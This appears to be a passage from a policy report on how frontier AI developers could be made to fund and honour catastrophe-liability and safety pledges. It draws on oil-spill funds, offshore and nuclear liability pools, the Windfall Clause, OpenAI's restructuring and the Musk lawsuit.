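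The treaty also requires each state to make sure that its companies pay, but sometimes they can't. The Lloyd's List article *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that the Funds waived interest on Iran's late contributions because sanctions had blocked the payments.

Shipowners still make some voluntary payments, even though the treaty has taken over. Under a contract called STOPIA, owners of small tankers reimburse the 1992 Fund for part of what it pays when their ships cause a spill. By November 2025, owners had entered 7,814 ships. Owners had something to gain by volunteering, because the contract helped persuade governments not to reopen the treaty and raise the legal limits on owners' liability.

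### How offshore operators guarantee one another

Offshore drilling has no equivalent treaty in force. Operators in the North Sea and nearby waters rely instead on a contract, the Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement (OPOL). They signed it on 4 September 1974 and it took effect on 1 May 1975, according to i-law's *Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement, 1974, as Amended*. They meant it to be temporary as well, but the treaty that governments drew up in 1977 to replace it never came into force.

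Each OPOL member accepts responsibility for up to $250 million per incident for pollution from its own wells and platforms, and nobody has to prove that it was careless. The rules of OPOL (2017) require a company to show that it can pay, usually with insurance, when it applies and for as long as it remains a member.

Members pay under the guarantee only if one of them fails. Suppose a small operator causes $200 million of damage, its insurer pays $120 million and the company goes bankrupt. The other members then pay the remaining $80 million between them. Because the operator that caused the damage risks its own money first, the guarantee encourages carelessness less than a layer in which everyone pays the same. It also gives members a reason to check an applicant's finances.

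Such checks matter because large parent companies don't always stay solvent. *Reply of USA* (Hall, 2018) reproduces a 2014 list of US companies with subsidiaries in OPOL. The list includes ATP, whose US parent had filed for bankruptcy in 2012, alongside Chevron and ConocoPhillips.

OPOL's limit is low. BP's 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost the company more than $60 billion, and OPOL's members responded by raising their limit from $120 million to $250 million. They can amend the contract with 75% of the votes cast, so they could also lower the limit. But the British authorities expect offshore operators to belong to OPOL or show in some other way that they can pay for a spill, so a member can't simply leave and keep drilling.

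### Proposals for frontier developers

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Trout (2024) proposes copying much of the nuclear regime. He would make developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims wouldn't have to prove fault and could claim only from the developer. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance. Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their work rather than take more care, but he gives no data for this figure.

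In his later work on regulation by insurance, Trout favours a specialised insurer or a mutual, which could borrow engineers from the developers. The engineers would add expertise, but they might hesitate to criticise a developer they could later work for.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme closer to OPOL. If a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others cover the rest. Suppose the damage is $60 billion and the developer responsible can pay $20 billion. Four rivals with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion.

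Friedman would base these shares on how risky each developer is, so that safer ones owe less. But the inputs he suggests are computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, which mostly measure size. A developer would owe the same whether it spent heavily on containing its models or cut its safety team. For safer developers to owe less, the formula would also need something like an inspection score.

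He also considers letting a developer keep some of its money if its collapse would do more harm, for example because it is close to a safety breakthrough. This exception could make the rule ineffective, because any large developer could claim to be indispensable after an accident, and rivals might agree if they depended on its models or expected to need the same favour. Friedman's idea of treating the rivals' payments as loans that the culprit has to repay would limit the harm from this exception.

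Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, criticises the many proposals that would let developers choose and pay the organisations that certify their safety, because this rewards lenient certifiers. He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay the resulting claims. He accepts that this won't work for the worst catastrophes, since claims far beyond an insurer's capital would bankrupt it, just as they would a developer. For those, he suggests punitive damages after near misses, government money, and shared liability on the Price-Anderson model.

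*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas into layers of insurance, with a mutual insurer for frontier developers and a government backstop for the largest losses. The mutual would also fund safety research, which would make it a funding commitment as well as an insurer. The report has more than 30 authors, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and insurers, but it says that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

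*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) argues for catastrophe bonds as another part of the tower. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a separate account, where it earns interest, and the developer pays them an extra $80 million a year for taking the risk. If a defined AI disaster happens, the $1 billion goes to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back. A bond like this costs more than a promise from a rival, but the money is set aside before the disaster. It also needs a definition of an AI disaster that a court can apply.

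### What insurers and lawmakers had done by late 2026

AI developers can't yet buy nearly this much insurance. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. That is a tenth of the private insurance on one US reactor site. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it. His company would benefit from a bigger market, but the low limits support his claim.

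Other insurers are pulling back from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses in 2026 that exclude claims over generative AI. A law that required $10 billion of insurance now might therefore amount to a ban, unless developers first set up a mutual insurer or the government sold the cover.

The bills before US lawmakers deal with liability or safety checks but wouldn't create a pool. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers pay for catastrophes even without proof of fault. It covers harm such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage, sets no limit on compensation and lets a victim claim the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model. But it doesn't require insurance, so victims could be awarded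 more than a developer is able to pay.

An Illinois bill uses very similar thresholds for nearly the opposite purpose. It would protect developers from civil liability for catastrophic harm, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. A developer protected from claims has little reason to insure against them or join a pool. Weil and Arnold (2025) make the more general point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability.

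Senator Josh Hawley has proposed making companies liable when they design AI agents recklessly, and he rejects any antitrust exemption for the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements between developers would probably survive antitrust law, but he would add an exemption to remove the doubt. Without one, lawyers might advise developers not to inspect each other's work, and inspection is the main benefit he hopes for.

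### How well the comparison holds

The nuclear pool has 95 reactors, while there are perhaps five or six frontier AI developers. If five developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor. The largest developers could probably pay that, since Anthropic took in $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026, but a smaller one might not be able to. A small pool also has an advantage, because a developer that expected to pay a quarter of the cost of a rival's disaster would have far more reason to watch that rival than the owner of one reactor has to watch 94 others.

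AI losses are also more likely to happen at the same time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so one fault could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, cited in aicentral's *The coverage gap*, says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but can't price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of simultaneous claims. A pool of developers wouldn't spread this risk much, because a disaster bad enough to require payments from its members could also frighten away their customers and investors.

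Japan did something similar after Fukushima. It had no pool like the American one, but the government made the other nuclear operators contribute to the compensation, and they did so while most of their own reactors stood idle. They still had a steady income from selling electricity, much of it generated at their other power stations. Anthropic, by contrast, had about $895 billion of spending commitments in 2026, and its suppliers would compete with disaster victims for its remaining cash. Money put up in advance, through catastrophe bonds or the forfeitable deposits that game theorists recommend, would be safer than a rival's promise to pay later.

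A reactor owner also has a strong private reason to avoid a meltdown, since it destroys the reactor. If an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, the model itself is undamaged, and the developer's losses would come mainly from lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. Weak liability rules would therefore do more harm in AI than in nuclear power.

Proving what caused an AI disaster may be harder still. Investigators can trace radiation to a plant and often match spilled oil to a ship, but an AI-assisted attack could involve a criminal, an app maker and models from two developers, one of which somebody had altered. The blogger aashishreddy argues that Price-Anderson worked because the chain from reactor failure to harm was clear. Even in nuclear power, claims that radiation from Three Mile Island had made people ill were in court for years and largely failed for lack of evidence.

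Under the oil treaty, the 1992 Fund can compensate victims of a spill from an unknown ship if they can show that the oil came from a tanker. An AI pool could likewise pay when a frontier model had clearly caused the harm but nobody could tell whose model it was. Members would dislike paying for harm caused by an unidentified model, but it would give them a reason to keep logs they could use to show that their own models were not responsible.

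The biggest gap is in enforcement. The NRC can act against the licence of a reactor owner that refuses to pay, but US developers need no licence to train or sell a model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft bill would let the government halt a model only through a federal court and only for a few specified kinds of imminent danger, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. An unpaid premium wouldn't meet either test, so lawmakers would have to add non-payment as a separate ground for suspension.

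Tanker insurance may be a better precedent for AI than reactor insurance, because many tankers are foreign. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil needs a certificate of insurance to enter a port in any country that has joined the treaty, wherever the ship is registered. Governments could require a similar certificate before a developer sold its models to businesses in their country, which would cover foreign developers that domestic licences don't. The requirement wouldn't cover models that anyone can download for free. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold the developer of such a model liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the model's release, but a developer with no assets in the country could ignore the judgment.

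## Whether a court could hold an AI developer to its pledge

To collect an unpaid pledge, a safety fund would probably have to sue the developer, because no US regulator can suspend a developer's licence for nonpayment. Courts have enforced the tobacco settlement's payments for more than two decades, but the cigarette makers had signed a contract, while most AI developers have only made announcements.

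*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed plan for a contract, proposed that AI developers agree in advance to give away a rising share of any extreme profits. The money would go to good causes in general, so safety research would have to compete for it. OpenAI helped fund the report, and O'Keefe had an OpenAI email address when it came out.

### How the clause sets a payment

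The payment depends on a developer's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A fixed dollar threshold could become too low if AI made the whole economy much larger. The report's illustrative rates work like income tax brackets. In its example, a developer earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

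| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 9.8% on average | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

When the report came out, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to trigger payments. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so payments would start at a profit of about $120 billion, which a few of the largest technology companies exceed. A company that earned $150 billion would owe $300 million, while Anthropic would owe nothing. The clause couldn't replace an annual safety fund, because most developers would pay nothing while they were building the dangerous systems.

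The small payments in the second bracket are designed to help a court enforce the pledge, since a developer that has paid for several years can't easily claim that it never meant to be bound.

### Whether directors may sign it

Directors' duty to act in their company's interests may not prevent them from giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, lets directors make reasonable charitable gifts. Its courts take guidance from the tax rules, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the one Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

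A payment under the clause could be much larger than that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should consider what the promise was expected to cost when the directors signed it. In their example, a developer has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060, which they estimate would cost $649 million in today's money. They take 10% off the value for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion. Both figures exceed what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015, but they rest on a deliberately optimistic guess about the developer's prospects.

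Stock options are a useful comparison. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. That would have been absurd pay from a company worth about $100 million earlier in 2005, but nobody could have known then how valuable the options would become.

The argument is persuasive when a developer is unlikely to earn a windfall, but it weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so directors are legally safest when the pledge is worth least. Shareholders would generally have three years from the signing to sue, and later payments wouldn't restart that period. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that even if shareholders sued in time, a Delaware court would refuse to block payments to an innocent charity with a contractual right to them.

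### When developers would join and stay

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether developers would want to sign such a clause. In its model, which builds on earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues, developers race to build an AI system that would transform society. Each developer chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows its progress. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every developer with nothing.

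The model also includes "enmity", which measures how bad it is for a developer if a rival wins. At 0, a rival's victory is as good as the developer's own, and at 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If all developers know each other's abilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second-placed developer divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Developers take the greatest risks when the race is close and enmity is high.

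Under the clause, the winner gives away part of the prize. Losers mind donations to good causes less than a rival's profits, so they have less to fear from losing, and everyone can be more careful. If the winner gives away a share τ, and donations are a fraction d as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose the winner's lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.8 and d is 0.2. The payoffs below are averages that allow for the chance of disaster, and winning everything safely is worth 1.

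| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 73% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% | 0% | 0.84 | 0.67 |

Both developers do better with a large pledge because the prize is worth little if a disaster is likely to destroy it. But a pledge of 10%, close to the payment in the 2060 example, hardly makes the race safer. Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from joining when competition is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

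These results depend on strong assumptions: the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, a disaster hurts all the developers equally, and no developer can earn a windfall without risking a disaster.

Bova and colleagues use the model to test whether developers would leave during the race, but they assume that the winner pays afterwards. Once the danger has passed, the winner in the example gets 1 if it keeps everything and 0.84 if it gives away 79%. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and say developers have good reason to look for a credible way to commit themselves.

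### What the recipient could win in court

The other party to the contract would be a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. If the developer had already earned its windfall and missed a payment, the distributor would have a fairly simple case. It could work out the debt from the developer's accounts and ask a court to order payment.

A developer with good lawyers might break the contract before the profits arrived, for example by selling its technology. The distributor would then have to prove the value of payments that might never have come due. *England & Wales & Windfalls* argues that English law offers no satisfactory remedy for many such breaches. The paper is part of a series that its author, a law student, shelved in 2023.

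English courts try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. But they compensate only for losses that both sides could have foreseen as reasonably likely when they signed. They can put a value on a lost chance unless they consider it "remote speculation". A 1% chance of receiving $488 billion is worth about $4.9 billion before any discount for delay, but a judge who thought a windfall too far-fetched could award nothing. The developer could then break the contract at little cost because of the same low odds that help to justify its directors in signing it.

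The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, an order to carry out the contract. English courts usually refuse to order it if money would be an adequate remedy, or if the claimant gave nothing in return for the promise. They also will not make the developer break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith, so the distributor might be unable to obtain the technology after a completed sale.

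This can make default profitable. Suppose a developer expects to owe $10 billion and thinks the distributor has a 40% chance of recovering all of it in court. Defaulting would then cost the developer $4 billion on average, plus legal fees, instead of $10 billion.

The contract could include a "basis clause", in which both sides agree that a windfall is a realistic prospect. This might stop the developer from later calling the windfall remote speculation. But a court could strike out the clause as a penalty if it led to damages out of all proportion to the distributor's legitimate interests.

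The parties could also let a panel of experts set the damages. English courts rarely overturn such decisions, but forecasts of AI progress vary so much that the result would depend heavily on who sat on the panel. The developer would push for sceptics of rapid progress, and it would know more about its own technology than any panel member.

Better drafting is more likely to help. The developer could promise to warn the distributor before transferring any important technology, which would give the distributor time to ask a court to stop the transfer. The distributor could take on some duties, so that the contract wasn't merely a gift. The developer could also promise shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order the delivery of something the claimant can't buy elsewhere.

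*England & Wales & Windfalls* also raises a milder concern about competition law. If developers loudly encouraged one another to sign, the British authorities might treat the contracts as an unlawful arrangement between competitors, which would make them void. The post therefore advises developers not to publicise the clause widely, but following that advice would lose much of the goodwill that O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a reason to sign.

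The remedies problem is serious for the Windfall Clause but much less serious for an ordinary safety fund. If a developer owes 1% of its audited revenue every March, a missed payment is a debt of a known amount, and the claimant doesn't have to persuade a judge that AI will transform the economy.

### Moving the money out of reach

A developer could also try to keep its own recorded profits low. The contract can fairly easily prevent it from assigning them to a subsidiary or sister company by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits. Paying dividends first wouldn't work well either, because Delaware companies can pay dividends only from what remains after allowing for their liabilities, which would include a binding payment under the clause.

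O'Keefe and colleagues also think a developer would gain little by selling its technology, because the sale price would count as profit. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds of any proceeds. Shareholders get $1 trillion if the developer keeps the technology, but only $800 billion if it sells the technology for $2.4 trillion.

This works if the price reflects what the technology is worth. But suppose a large shareholder privately believes that one division is about to produce a windfall. The developer could transfer the division to a company that hasn't signed the clause, take shares in return and give them to its own shareholders. If the division still looked ordinary, the developer would record little profit, and the shareholders would later collect the windfall through the other company. To undo the deal, the distributor might have to prove both what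 the division was worth and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

In a merger, the surviving company normally takes on the old company's debts, but a buyer of assets often doesn't. The contract therefore needs a rule on asset sales like the one in the tobacco settlement.

Insolvency is harder to guard against. A distributor owed cash would usually share what was left after secured lenders had been paid with the other unsecured creditors. If it held shares, it would get nothing until all the creditors had been paid in full. Promising shares might make a court order easier to obtain, but it would leave the distributor worse off if the developer collapsed.

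### How OpenAI removed its profit cap

OpenAI once had something like a windfall clause in its structure. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a company under its control and limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected lower limits for later rounds. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit.

The Economist reported in 2023 that the limits would rise by 20% a year from 2025, turning a limit of 100 times into about 620 times after ten years. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the limits and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

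Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old limits would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit got anything.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

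The new terms are better for the nonprofit up to about $1.35 trillion and worse above that, leaving aside its right to extra shares and any later dilution of its stake. It gained a share of ordinary success but gave up most of its claim to the extreme profits that the cap was meant to capture.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the restructuring in court. State attorneys general supervise charities because the people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue it themselves. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the nonprofit's control.

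In October 2025 both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead. Under the terms they negotiated, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a safety committee can stop the release of a model. The terms didn't preserve the profit cap.

An attorney general can demand documents and doesn't have to show a personal loss, which makes the office a stronger enforcer than a distributor under the Windfall Clause. But attorneys general choose which cases to bring and can settle for less than the original promise. Their authority over charities covers the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment much more clearly than a pledge by an ordinary company.

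Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's company is now one too. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A researcher whose grant had stopped couldn't sue under this rule without buying shares, and even then the courts would give the directors a lot of freedom.

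### Musk's attempt to enforce the founding purpose

Elon Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He had given about $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He claimed that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning it into a moneymaking business. OpenAI replied that his gifts came without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

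On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Fortune (2026). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that under the verdict form, jurors had to stop there, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The jury was advisory, and the judge adopted its finding two days later.

The profit cap mattered to the dispute over whether Musk had sued in time. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on profit. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019, according to the Daily Journal. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to The American Bazaar.

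A donor who wants to sue over a gradual change of purpose may be too early at first and too late once the change is obvious. A pledge to pay on fixed dates largely avoids this problem, since each missed instalment normally gives the recipient a new claim with its own time limit.

Musk announced that he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). According to Mondaq's account, written after 10 August, he had asked the judge for the separate judgment he needed for an immediate appeal, but she hadn't granted it and he had filed no notice of appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were also unresolved. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that the judge appointed a mediator in July to seek a settlement. The case hasn't resolved whether a donor can enforce OpenAI's founding purpose, and a settlement could mean that no court ever decides.

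### What an announcement alone creates

A developer that announces a pledge hasn't necessarily made a contract. A contract usually requires each side to give something, and a statement of a company's plans may not be an offer.

US courts can enforce a promise if somebody reasonably relied on it and it would be unjust not to. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of US law, a promise to donate to charity is binding even without proof of reliance, but California and New York still require some actual reliance. In one of the Restatement's examples, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments for a fundraising campaign and dies after paying two. The donor's estate owes the rest.

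That donor had named a recipient, a sum and a schedule. If Northlake promised a particular laboratory $5 million a year for five years and the laboratory hired staff as a result, the laboratory would have a good case, though the court might award it only what it had spent. If Northlake announced only that it would spend 1% of its revenue on safety research, no laboratory could show that any of the money was meant for it. An outsider who sued over OpenAI's 20% compute pledge would face the same difficulty, as would a charity that sued under Britain's aid law, which Parliament could also have repealed.

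Customers may have a claim if a pledge misled them. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against deceptive statements that are likely to affect what people buy, and California also lets customers sue if they lost money because of such statements. In *Kasky v. Nike*, which a Californian activist brought, the state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as advertising, even though some appeared in press releases and letters.

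Breaking a promise is not in itself deception, so the customer would generally have to show that the developer never intended to keep the promise or lied about what it was already doing. A pledge to spend a fifth of compute on safety is therefore much harder to challenge than a claim to have spent that much last year. A pledge that requires annual reports would produce claims about past spending, which a court can test against the company's records.

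A similar distinction applies to what companies tell investors. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, who had promoted the company's ethics code, resigned for violating it. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their claim because it considered the code "inherently aspirational". In 2023, by contrast, a subsidiary of the asset manager DWS paid $19 million to settle US regulators' charges that it had misstated how it used environmental and social research in its investments.

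A developer that sells shares to the public takes on more legal risk. If the offering documents contain a false statement that matters to investors, the company can be liable even if it didn't intend to deceive them. The legal protection for companies' forecasts also doesn't cover initial public offerings. But investors would struggle to base a claim on the Anthropic founders' pledges, because the prospectus calls them non-binding. Investors would also have to show a loss, which is harder because a company that skips a donation has more money left for its shareholders. They might be able to show one if the share price fell when the truth came out.

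Even a successful claim for deception would probably not fund safety research, because fines usually go to the government and damages go to the customers or investors who sued. Nike's 2003 settlement was an exception, as the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to a group that monitors working conditions in factories.
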